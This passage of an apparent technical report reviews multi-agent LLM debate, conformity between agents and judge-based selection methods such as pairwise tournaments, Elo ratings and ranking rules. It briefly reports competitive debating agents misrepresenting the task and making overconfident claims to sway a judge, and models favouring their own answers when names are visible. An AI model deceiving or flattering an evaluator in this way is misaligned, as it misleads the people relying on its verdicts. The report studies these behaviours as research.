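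They also tested whether the agents respond to the quality of an argument, using correct and incorrect arguments of equal length with every mention of the answer removed. In all four combinations of model and test, the correct argument left agents more inclined towards the right answer than the incorrect one did. That contradicts the assumption behind the martingale, at least for these models.

Discussion can also destroy correct answers that a judge might have used. In one Qwen3-4B team, the accuracy of the vote on 300 questions rose from 72.3 to 76.3 percent over five rounds, while the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly (oracle accuracy) fell from 84.0 to 76.3 percent. By the end, the vote was right whenever any agent was. A judge that only selects from the last round's answers could therefore do no better than the vote, while a perfect judge selecting from the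 first round's answers could have reached 84.0 percent.

The largest gains come from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave three agents running on different models a set of characters' statements and asked them to work out who was a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). Each agent first proposed a full solution. The team then discussed the characters one by one, and agents could revise their answers after each discussion. A vote on each character decided the final solution. The share of fully correct solutions rose from 17.3 percent before the debate to 69.3 percent after it on puzzles with four characters, and from 3.3 to 36.0 percent on puzzles with eight.

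These puzzles suit debate because an agent can show that a solution is wrong by pointing to a contradiction. But the agents spent far more time on each puzzle during debate than on their first proposals, and Wu and colleagues did not compare them with agents that worked through the characters on their own, so some of the improvement may come from working step by step. Wu and colleagues also found that the models' reasoning ability mattered much more than the order of discussion, the number of passes or whether agents could read one another's confidence.

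Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with agents revising alone. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on difficult mathematics and science questions. In one condition the agents read their peers' reasoning, and in another they received the same request to revise but saw only their own earlier answer. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone and was never more accurate. All three models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the system cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, so an agent may often have read an answer without the step that justified it.

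The agents' instructions also affect their accuracy. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of instructions for pairs of agents looking for errors in another model's work. Competitive agents argued for opposite verdicts, consensus-seeking agents tried to agree, and collaborative agents supplied evidence that the other had missed. They were scored on F2, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, and gives more weight to the first. For GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama-3.1-70B, the better agent scored 81.0 alone. The pair scored 83.5 when collaborating, 82.1 when seeking consensus and 62.1 when competing.

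Collaborating agents still scored higher than single agents and voting when Chen and colleagues gave all three methods the same number of model calls. But collaboration did not help every pair. When GPT-4o-mini worked with a much weaker model, the pair scored 79.4, slightly less than GPT-4o-mini alone.

*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026), a much larger experiment with more than 10,000 groups of agents, also found that discussion raised accuracy on mathematics questions. Agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, which have no answer key, group opinion often drifted to the political right.

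### Agreement without new evidence

An agent conforms when it adopts a view because others hold it or sound sure of it, without learning anything new about the question. This can be reasonable. Agreement among six independent experts is good evidence even if they give no reasons, but agreement among six copies of one model is much weaker evidence.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured conformity in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question alone, then read six simulated peers' answers, such as "I go with (B)", without any reasoning from the peers, and answered again. In the baseline, where three peers were right and the other three each chose a different wrong answer, the models abandoned 15.6 percent of their initially correct answers. They abandoned 62.9 percent when all six peers gave the same wrong answer.

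Correct peers helped less than wrong peers hurt, perhaps partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. When all six peers were right, the models corrected 51.5 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7 percent in the baseline. Results also varied widely between models. When all six peers were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 percent of its correct answers, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4 percent.

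Wu and colleagues found a similar spread in real debates. When most of the team was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4 percent of the time, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, did so only 3.6 percent of the time. Such reversals were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other change of mind.

Conformity can build on itself if each agent reads what earlier agents chose. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Only some groups could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The researchers ran eight separate groups of 720 agents for each way of displaying the counts, with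 13 models.

The displayed counts pulled the agents' recommendations away from their independent choices. By the study's measure, the average shift was about nine times as large as among people when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when the most recommended songs came first. In 15 of 16 human groups, people's choices moved back towards their independent preferences over time, but the agents' choices did so much less consistently. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were ranked. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real songs and the agents read lyrics. Taste in songs also has no right answer, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy a team would lose.

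Researchers often call conformity between agents sycophancy, a term that originally meant a model agreeing with its user at the expense of the truth. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) lists several forms it takes in debates, including agreeing before a proper discussion and following a peer that sounds certain. It scores an agent by checking, after each disagreement, whether the agent's next answer shows independent reasoning or repeats what another agent said. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams, agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5 percent of the time. Reading just two peers was enough to produce high conformity.

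Agents can also keep their initial answers despite discussion. Qian had small committees of more recent models, including GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions on politics and society. In every configuration, over 90 percent of the final choices matched the initial ones. These questions had no correct answer, so keeping an opinion was not a mistake, and the finding does not contradict the experiments on factual questions. But it does mean that a long, lively discussion may have had almost no effect on the outcome.

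### Can a team reduce conformity?

The easiest precaution is to have agents answer privately first, as most debates already do, but this does not stop them from switching to their peers' answers later. The models in Qu and colleagues' experiment switched even though they could see their own private answers. The benefit comes from keeping the first answers and passing them to the vote or the judge, as Ji and colleagues' open committee does.

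Agents also vote differently when they can see names or votes. In Tian and colleagues' standard procedure, agents could not see which model had written an answer or how others had voted. When the researchers revealed the votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8 percent of the time, up from 54.1 percent. Revealing the models' names made GPT-5 vote for itself more often, and its share of wins rose from 29.8 to 40.9 percent. Ties also increased, from 14.1 to 23.2 percent of questions.

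Changing the agents' instructions has helped less. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a prompt that rewards agents for being correct did not reduce the number of right answers they gave up. Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect before finalising an answer. This made the models less willing to change their minds, so they resisted good corrections as well as bad ones.

A team can also assign an agent to disagree. Qian did this by instructing agents to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the committee, and in 9.5 to 19.3 percent under hostile ones. They still rarely changed their positions, so the assigned dissent mostly changed the tone of the debate.

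Dissent can hurt performance when an agent has to defend a verdict whether or not it is true. Chen and colleagues found that competitive agents misrepresented the task and made overconfident claims to win over the judge. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone, but the score fell to 24.9 when it debated DeepSeek-R1 under these rules. However, Qian cites Kenton and colleagues (2024), who found that competitive debate helped a judge when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not.

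Chen and colleagues' collaborative rules still call for criticism but do not assign agents a side. Each agent looks for weaknesses in both arguments, including its own, and accepts points that hold up. Software checks that the agents' quotations appear in the source material. This check can expose an invented quotation no matter how many agents repeat it, but it does not test whether a genuine quotation supports the conclusion.

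## How does the judge choose?

When the agents have finished, with or without a discussion, the judge turns their candidate answers into one. It can read the candidates one at a time, in pairs or all together, and it can return scores, preferences, a ranking or a new text. The method affects how well the judge can tell candidates apart and the number of model calls (single requests to a language model).

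### Scoring candidates one at a time

In the simplest method, the judge receives the question, one candidate and usually a list of criteria, and returns a score. The software repeats this for every candidate and reports the one with the highest score. Each candidate takes one call, and the calls can all run at the same time. The software can also reject every candidate if none reaches a minimum score, whereas a comparison only shows which candidate is better.

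The main weakness is ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scale ran from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When the top answers tie, the software must pick one of them at random. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the reported answer has an average quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

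Selector quality measures how much a selection method improves on a random pick:

selector quality = (judge's pick − random pick) ÷ (best candidate − random pick)

Each term is an average quality over many questions. A random pick gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1. Choosing by GPT-5's scores got only 0.21. The more usual check is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores, which was a respectable 0.47 across all answers. But much of that came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall. The judge has to choose among answers to the same prompt, and there the correlation was 0.27.

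### Comparing pairs

A judge can instead receive the question and two candidates, and return the better one or a tie. This makes small differences easier to notice. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives the example of two solutions to a problem about arranging seven numbers around a circle. Both find the same patterns, but one leaves out the circle's rotations and answers 8 instead of 56. Five judges compared the solutions side by side. Four preferred the correct one, and the fifth, which checked only units, had no preference.

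When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and selector quality rose from 0.21 to 0.61. Both quality figures are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The advantage did not hold consistently when the judge had to choose among four answers.

Judges often favor a candidate because it is listed first or second, so most systems ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed. Guan and Du keep the judge's preference only if it is the same both times, and otherwise choose at random.

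The software then needs a rule for turning the results into a ranking. The simplest rule ranks candidates by their wins minus their losses. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) uses this rule to choose among translations and traces the idea to Ramon Llull, who proposed it for elections in the 13th century.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate i a positive strength qᵢ, and assumes that

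P(i beats j) = qᵢ ÷ (qᵢ + qⱼ)

Suppose each pair of three candidates meets 15 times, with different judges or with one judge whose answers vary.

| Candidate | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Wins minus losses | Strength q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 12 | +14 | 4 |
| B | 5 | – | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | – | −14 | 1 |

The software searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Here 4, 2 and 1 fit exactly. With these strengths, A should beat B with probability 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or two-thirds, and A won 10 of their 15 comparisons. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well.

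If the judge compares every pair equally often, this ranking is the same as the one from counting wins. The model is more useful when some comparisons are missing. If the judge had never compared A with C, their results against B would still give strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and the model would predict that the judge prefers A to C 80 percent of the time. But the model cannot represent a circle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Guan and Du found that their judges' preferences were consistent in 89 to 98 percent of groups of three.

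### Tournaments and Elo ratings

Comparing every pair of eight candidates takes 28 matches. A knockout tournament needs only seven, because each match eliminates one candidate, but it produces a single winner instead of a full ranking. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes a knockout in which the judge compares only candidates with different answers, which avoids unnecessary calls to choose between two that agree.

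Guan and Du had GPT-5.2 write eight solutions to each of 93 competition problems, then ran a knockout in which five smaller models judged every match. Each judge looked at one aspect of the solutions, such as logical soundness, and the solution with more votes advanced. The final winner was correct on 39.8 percent of the problems. When the same five judges approved or rejected each solution separately, the most approved one was correct on 36.6 percent, and a majority vote of the solutions was correct on 26.9 percent. The knockout's lead over separate approval is only three problems, but it was the best method in 14 of the study's 15 combinations of model and test.

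An unlucky draw can eliminate a good candidate early. Reshuffling the matches made little difference when Guan and Du tried it, because most problems had several correct candidates. A lone correct candidate among eight is more likely to be eliminated, since it has to win three matches in a row. If it wins each with probability 0.85, it wins the tournament about 61 percent of the time.

A Swiss tournament, common in chess, keeps every candidate to the end and pairs those with similar records. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models by their skill as therapists, found that four such rounds gave nearly the same ranking as comparing every pair, at about half the cost.

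Elo ratings also come from chess. Each candidate has a rating R, and before a match between A and B, A's expected result is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits the size of the change. If two candidates start at 1200 and K is 32, the winner rises to 1216 and the loser falls to 1184. A candidate rated 1200 gains about 24 points for beating one rated 1400, while the favorite would have gained about 8 for winning. The formula for E is the Bradley–Terry formula with q = 10^(R ÷ 400), but Elo updates the ratings after each match. The order of the matches therefore affects the ratings, but new candidates can join at any time.

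Google's AI co-scientist is a team of agents that keeps producing research hypotheses as it runs. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a generation agent proposes hypotheses based on the scientific literature, a proximity agent groups similar ones, and a reflection agent criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs in an "idea tournament", and the results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating. The comparisons are simulated scientific debates, with longer debates for the leading hypotheses. The system also summarises why hypotheses win or lose and passes this to the other agents. One of these, the evolution agent, simplifies or extends existing ideas, and the new versions enter the tournament too.

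A high rating means that the judge favored a hypothesis, possibly because it is convincingly written. Only an experiment can show whether it is true. *EvoSci* (2026) uses a simpler tournament with the same limitation. It tells the judge that a top AI conference accepted one of two ideas and rejected the other, and gives the judge's choice one point in each of five rounds. The judge has to choose one idea even if both are bad, so the top-ranked idea may still not be worth pursuing.

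### Ranking the whole set

A judge can also read all the candidates in one call. In the main experiments of Ji and colleagues, the judge received the question, the answer options and eight agents' reasoning in random order, without the agents' names or chosen answers. It then ranked the candidates, and the software discarded any ranking that did not list each one exactly once. In a smaller test, the judge placed a correct candidate above an incorrect one 68 percent of the time when it could read both the reasoning and the answers, compared with about 65 percent when it had only one of the two.

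More candidates also give a judge more chances to pick a flawed one. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking a sound piece of research over four to seven flawed ones than over just one. Part of the drop occurs because the judge has to get more comparisons right. A judge that prefers the sound candidate to any one flawed candidate 90 percent of the time would rank it above all five flawed candidates only 59 percent of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

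The easiest way to use a ranking is to report the candidate at the top. But this ignores how many agents gave each answer, while a majority vote ignores the ranking. Ji and colleagues combine the two by giving each candidate a weight

wᵢ = (k − i)ᵗ

where k is the number of candidates and i is the rank, counted from 0. The software adds up the weights behind each answer and reports the answer with the highest total. With eight candidates and t = 1, the top candidate therefore has a weight of 8 and the last has a weight of 1.

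If t = 0, every weight is 1 and the rule is a majority vote. As t grows, higher-ranked candidates count for more. At t = 5, the top candidate's weight is 8⁵, or 32,768, which exceeds the other seven weights combined (29,008), so the top candidate always wins.

In the medical question given to the eight agents, thiamine is correct and lorazepam is wrong. The table shows two possible rankings, one for the original team and one for a team in which five agents answered thiamine.

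| Rank | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at t = 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Three thiamine answers | thiamine | thiamine | lorazepam | thiamine | lorazepam | lorazepam | lorazepam | lorazepam |
| Five thiamine answers | lorazepam | thiamine | thiamine | thiamine | thiamine | lorazepam | thiamine | lorazepam |

In the team with three thiamine answers, lorazepam wins a majority vote by five to three. With t = 1, thiamine wins by 20 (8 + 7 + 5) to 16 (6 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1).

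In the team with five thiamine candidates, the judge wrongly ranks a lorazepam candidate first, so reporting its first choice gives lorazepam. The vote gives thiamine. So does the hybrid rule, under which thiamine scores 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 24 and lorazepam scores 8 + 3 + 1 = 12. Thiamine also wins at t = 2, 3 and 4, because the thiamine candidates ranked just below the top together outweigh the lorazepam candidate ranked first.

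The hybrid can also do worse than the judge's first choice. If only three agents answered thiamine and the judge ranked them 1st, 6th and 7th, the judge's first choice would be right, but the hybrid would report lorazepam by 23 to 13. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the hybrid with t from 2 to 4 was more accurate overall than either the vote or the judge's first choice. Like a vote, the hybrid depends on some answers matching. If every answer is different, there are no weights to add together, so the judge's first choice wins for any t above 0.

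### Panels of judges

A team can give the same candidates to several judges and combine their verdicts by voting, averaging or counting approvals. If three judges each choose the better of two candidates 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if the judges run on the same model with the same instructions.

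Guan and Du's results suggest that giving the judges different criteria helps. On the competition problems, a knockout with one general judge per match scored 28.0 percent. Asking that judge five times and taking a vote raised the score to 31.2 percent, while using five judges that each examined a different aspect raised it to 39.8 percent. Users can also change the criteria to suit their preferences. When the researchers added a judge for conciseness and counted its vote three times, the selected solutions became 8 to 16 percent shorter, and the number of correct answers fell by at most three.

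Quarkus' *Parallel voting and adaptive model selection*, a guide for Java programmers, shows how to use a panel to improve a single candidate. One agent writes a short story, and three critics score its style, originality and how well it engages the reader from 0 to 10. The software averages the scores and passes the critics' suggestions to an editor agent, which rewrites the story. The scoring and rewriting repeat until the average reaches 8.5 or five rounds have passed, so the whole process takes at most 21 calls.

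The average can hide a serious weakness, since scores of 10, 10 and 5.5 are enough to pass. If no version passes in five rounds, the user receives the editor's last rewrite with the previous version's score. *EvoSci* replaces the plain average with a meta-reviewer agent that reads several reviews and writes a single one. That agent can consider the reasons behind the scores, but it can also misjudge them.

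### Synthesis and a complete example

Synthesis usually takes one call, in which the judge receives the question and all the candidates. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) applies this to multiple-choice questions. It splits up the problem, has several agents analyse it and merges their analyses in a separate step. Fixed rules control each stage, which makes the results easier to reproduce. The final answer must be one of the listed options, so the merge step can combine arguments but has far fewer possible outputs than a judge that writes a long report.

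A judge can also select when a candidate is good enough and synthesize when none is. *Reasoning Court* (Wu and Cardie, 2025) describes a small system that does this for questions requiring several facts from Wikipedia. Two agents work at the same time without communicating. Each alternates between reasoning and looking up text, and must answer within five or seven steps, depending on the test. The judge receives the question, both answers and the full record of each agent's reasoning, searches and retrieved text. It checks whether the reasoning follows from the evidence and picks the better-supported answer. If both are inadequate, it works out its own answer from the evidence or, if necessary, from what the model learned in training.

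In one example, the agents had to decide whether Turteltaub and Kronick were both television writers. The first agent said yes because Turteltaub had worked in television production. The second said no because the text described only Kronick as a writer. The judge noticed the unsupported step in the first agent's reasoning and reported the second agent's answer.

With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the system answered 42.2 percent of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test of combining facts, compared with 36.2 percent for a single agent of the same type. On FEVER, a test of checking claims, it scored 74.0 against 64.8 percent. Wu and Cardie also counted how often the judge was right when at least one agent was wrong:

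| The agents' answers | FEVER | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one incorrect | 80 of 95 | 48 of 53 |
| Different incorrect answers, or both empty | 5 of 34 | 10 of 143 |
| The same incorrect answer | 1 of 88 | 0 of 115 |

The judge was good at settling disagreements but almost never overturned a shared mistake. On HotpotQA it passed over a correct answer only five times, while in 258 cases neither agent had found one. A better judge would have helped much less on this test than better agents. The whole process averaged 8.8 calls per HotpotQA question, nearly all by the two agents.

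### Judges that gather evidence

The judge in Reasoning Court depends on what the agents found, but other judges can search for evidence themselves. For the medical question, such a judge could look up current guidelines on treating confusion with abnormal eye movements instead of relying on its memory and the agents' arguments.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of judge by its procedure. The judge chooses something to check, checks it, records the result, and uses that result to reach a verdict or decide what to check next. The steps may be fixed in advance or depend on earlier results. A system that only asks for the same overall score several times does not qualify, even if it gives each judge a different name.

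An earlier version of the survey by You and colleagues divides the judges' tools by purpose. Some tools collect evidence. CodeVisionary, for instance, runs the programs it judges, takes screenshots and searches the web. Other tools test whether a particular step is correct. HERMES translates mathematical reasoning into a formal language and passes it to a theorem prover, while VerifiAgent chooses among a search engine, a Python interpreter and a theorem prover. These judges contain verifiers in the sense used in this report, although the model still decides what to test and interprets the result.

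The measured benefits of giving a judge tools are uneven. You et al. compared judges on fixed pairs of answers. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 83.7 percent, about ten points more than the best judge without tools. But on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, it scored 66.7 percent, slightly below the 67.7 percent scored by RM-R1, a model trained to judge by reasoning alone. VerifiAgent, running on a small general-purpose model, scored 45.5 percent. These tests are a poor measure of the value of gathering evidence, because a well-trained judge can often decide between two finished answers just by reading them. Tools should help more when the text leaves out something essential, such as whether a program runs. But they also add new sources of error, since a judge may check the wrong claim or misread a correct result.

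### The cost in model calls

The table gives the number of judge calls made after the agents have produced their candidates, if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

| Method | Calls for n candidates | Calls for 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking the whole set, with or without the hybrid rule | 1 | 1 |
| Synthesis | 1 | 1 |
| Scoring one at a time | n | 8 |
| Scoring by a panel of three | 3n | 24 |
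| Knockout | 2(n − 1) | 14 |
| Knockout with a panel of five | 10(n − 1) | 70 |
| Four Swiss rounds | 4n | 32 |
| Comparing every pair | n(n − 1) | 56 |

An Elo tournament takes two calls per match, and the developer decides how many matches to run. Simulated debates between the candidates need more.

Calls also differ in length. A single call that ranks eight candidates includes the text of all eight, so it uses about as many tokens for that text as eight separate scoring calls. Comparing every pair in both orders sends each candidate to the judge 14 times. Guan and Du estimate that their knockout uses up to four times as many input tokens as separate approval by the same judges. The knockout is also slower, because each round has to wait for the winners of the previous one.

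A judge with tools may settle one question with a single search and need dozens of steps for another, so developers usually need to limit the number of checks.

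## When does a judge do better than a vote?

A judge adds at least one model call, and often dozens, to a process that a majority vote finishes for free. To be worth the cost, it has to report correct answers that the vote would miss. For any team that reports one of its own candidates, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, split accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = oracle accuracy × share of those questions on which the team picks a correct candidate

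Ji and colleagues divide the second factor in two. A judge may fail to recognise the correct candidate, or it may recognise it but the rule that turns its ranking into an answer does not select it. Because they tested these failures separately, their study is the most informative on when a judge is worth having.

### A committee that follows its majority

Their first experiment compared four ways of answering 2,450 questions from MedXpertQA, a difficult medical test. Every agent and judge ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the researchers repeated each method three times.

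| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 39.88% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote of five | 41.06% | 4.96 |
| Open committee with a judge | 42.20% | 10.73 |
| Evidence board with a judge | 41.89% | 6.07 |

The committee beat the vote by 1.14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 1.90) but used more than twice as many tokens. The evidence board's lead of 0.83 points could be due to chance. The teams' reported answers fell 13.13 to 14.38 points short of oracle accuracy, so the judges recovered very little of what the agents had found.

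The most telling cases are those in which the most common first answer was wrong and a smaller number of agents had the right one. In these cases, the open committee reported the most frequent wrong answer 73.25 percent of the time, even though its final judge received every answer from before and after the discussion. Adding a judge therefore does not, by itself, protect a correct minority. The evidence board did somewhat better, reporting the most frequent wrong answer 59.61 percent of the time. This may be because its judge could not see how many agents supported each answer. But its agents also never read one another's work, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

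Ji and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. At that setting, five requests to one model tend to produce similar answers, which is probably part of why a vote among five agents beat a single agent by only 1.18 points.

In a separate test, longer discussion did not consistently improve accuracy, whether teams of five agents talked in a star, a ring, a hierarchy or a complete network in which everyone read everyone else. Under the usual stopping rule, 90 to 95 percent of discussions ended after one round, because the agents agreed or one answer had enough confident support. When the researchers forced every team to continue for six rounds, token use rose from about 8 or 9 times that of a single agent to between 33 and 49 times.

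### Can the judge recognise a correct answer?

To study recognition separately, Ji and colleagues removed the discussion and had a judge rank sets of eight independent candidates. They measured its reliability with rank AUC, which is the probability that the judge ranks a random correct candidate above a random incorrect one from the same set:

rank AUC = pairs in which the correct candidate ranks higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate

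A judge that ranks at random has a rank AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one has a rank AUC of 1. Suppose three of eight candidates answer thiamine, the correct treatment, and the other five answer lorazepam. Pairing each correct candidate with each incorrect one gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. If the judge ranks the thiamine candidates second, third and fourth, each ranks above four of the five lorazepam candidates, so the judge gets 12 pairs right and has a rank AUC of 0.8. But its first choice is wrong, so a fairly high rank AUC does not guarantee a correct answer.

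The main test covered 15,336 questions from four benchmarks and about 824,000 such pairs. For each question, the researchers also calculated the share of all collected candidates that were correct. Where this share was lowest, rank AUC fell below 0.5, meaning the judge did worse than chance, because the wrong arguments were more convincing to it than the right ones. Reliability rose steeply as the share increased. According to a curve fitted to the results, it was halfway between chance and its highest level when 14.7 percent of the candidates were correct.

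To test whether the judge does better simply because it sees more correct candidates, Ji and colleagues showed it exactly two correct and six incorrect candidates for each of 12,184 questions. The same pattern appeared, with the halfway point at 12.2 percent. A more likely explanation is that when a model rarely solves a question, its correct and incorrect arguments are also hard to tell apart. This makes judges less useful, since these are the questions on which a correct minority most needs one.

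The halfway point was higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, at 28.6 percent for multiple-choice questions and 36.9 percent for open ones. Reliability also varied among the ordinary tests. With DeepSeek as both author and judge, average rank AUC was 0.907 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 0.836 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. So a developer can't assume that a judge that scores well on one test will be as reliable on another.

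The judge seems to respond to the content of the arguments. In 713 sets where correct candidates were outnumbered, the researchers swapped the arguments among the candidates and left the answers in place. Rank AUC fell to 0.482, about what a random ranking would give.

### The same candidates under three rules

A ranking affects the team's answer only if the team uses it. Ji and colleagues next took 81,390 stored sets of eight candidates, five sets for each of 16,278 questions, and changed only the rule for choosing the answer.

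| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.53% |
| Majority vote | 63.82% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Hybrid of vote and ranking (t from 2 to 4) | 70.82–70.95% |

The judge's first choice beat the vote on all five tests. The margin ranged from 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro to 10.6 on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. The hybrid, which gives candidates more weight the higher the judge ranks them, did even better. When the researchers shuffled the judge's rankings, accuracy fell to 42.47 percent, so the gain came from the judge's preferences.

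These averages hide a group of questions on which the judge did harm:

| Share of the question's candidates that were correct | Judge's first choice compared with the vote |
|---|---|
| Above 0 but below 12.5% | +6.02 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | +7.87 points |
| Above 62.5% but below 100% | −3.22 points |

When most candidate answers are right, a vote rarely fails, and a judge mainly adds a risk of picking one of the few wrong ones. About a fifth of the questions were of this kind. In an easier set of questions the share would be larger, and the judge's overall advantage could disappear. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a selector trained to choose among answers. On questions where most sampled answers were right, voting was more than 99 percent accurate and the selector added nothing. The selector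 helped on the other questions, and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it reduced the overall selection error from 24.7 to 3.1 percent.

The replay included the same 2,450 medical questions as the first experiment. On these, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 7.9 points, while the open committee had beaten it by 1.14. A judge may well work better when it reads independent arguments and doesn't know which answer is popular, but these results don't establish that, because the two experiments also differed in temperature, instructions and number of candidates.

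The main reason for caution about the size of these gains is the instructions given to the candidates. To get varied arguments, Ji and colleagues asked each candidate to consider a particular answer option, moving through the options in turn. Candidates could reject the suggestion, but some probably argued for an option they would not otherwise have chosen. On hard questions, the researchers also collected up to 128 attempts instead of the usual 16, stopping once they had enough correct and incorrect ones. A vote among these candidates may therefore be weaker than a vote in an ordinary team.

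When Mimo v2.5 wrote 16 candidates per question with its optional reasoning turned off, the vote was right only 20.28 percent of the time, while the first choice of the judge, DeepSeek, was right 57.73 percent of the time. With reasoning turned on, the vote was right 61.83 percent of the time on the same questions, and the judge's lead shrank from 37 points to 3. The simplest explanation is that Mimo, when it could not reason first, often just defended the option it had been asked to consider. If so, the 37-point lead is weak evidence of how much a judge helps a normal team.

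### What happens with more candidates?

The judge's advantage over the vote was largest in the smallest sets of candidates. When DeepSeek wrote and ranked the candidates, the judge led by 13.52 points with two candidates and by 0.75 with fourteen. With sixteen, the vote led by 0.34. The differences at fourteen and sixteen were not statistically significant.

The result for two candidates is easy to understand. If they agree, there is nothing to decide, and if they disagree, a vote has to pick one at random. When each is right with probability p, independently of the other, the vote is right with probability

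p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

which is no better than asking one agent. A judge can at least read the two arguments. As the set grows, correct answers have more chance to accumulate votes. Ties do not explain the whole pattern, however, because sets with an odd number of candidates, which tie less often, gave almost the same voting accuracy as their even neighbours.

With sixteen candidates, the judge's first choice still beat the vote by 20.8 points in sets where some, but fewer than a quarter, of the candidates were correct. The vote was ahead by 8.2 points when at least a quarter were correct, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A judge doesn't stop helping at a fixed number of candidates, since it was still about 3 points ahead on sixteen of Mimo's reasoned candidates.

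Judging cost little. Ji and colleagues estimate that it cost $0.10 to $0.39 per 1,000 additional correct answers with up to six candidates. With fourteen, it cost $6.28, mostly because there were so few additional correct answers to divide the cost by. That is still less than a cent per additional correct answer, but DeepSeek is a cheap model and the estimate assumes a large discount for repeated input.

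More candidates help a vote only when the correct answer is the one the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes this problem on hard science questions. Oracle accuracy, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, still rises with more candidates. For sixteen attempts that are each right 30 percent of the time, it is 99.7 percent. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about long videos, doubling the candidates from eight to sixteen raised oracle accuracy from 78.8 to 82.5 percent, but raised the vote's accuracy only from 58.9 to 59.0 percent.

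### Do other studies agree?

Ji and colleagues used only two models, and nearly all their questions had a fixed set of options. Because they replayed stored candidate answers, no agent could respond to a judge or to another agent. Their results may not apply to long reports, programs or live discussions. Three other studies compare a vote with a judge on the same candidates, and their results are mixed.

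| Study and test | Candidates | Judge | Vote | Judge's choice | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komiyama, AIME 2024 | 5 | Same model | 88.1% | 85.4% | 91.3% |
| Komiyama, GPQA-Diamond | 5 | Same model | 70.1% | 69.1% | 86.0% |
| Agrawal, GSM8K | 4 | Stronger model | 88.5% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Agrawal, MATH-500 | 4 | Stronger model | 56.4% | 66.0% | 68.8% |
| *Selecting or Solving?*, Video-Holmes | 8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 62.0% | 78.8% |

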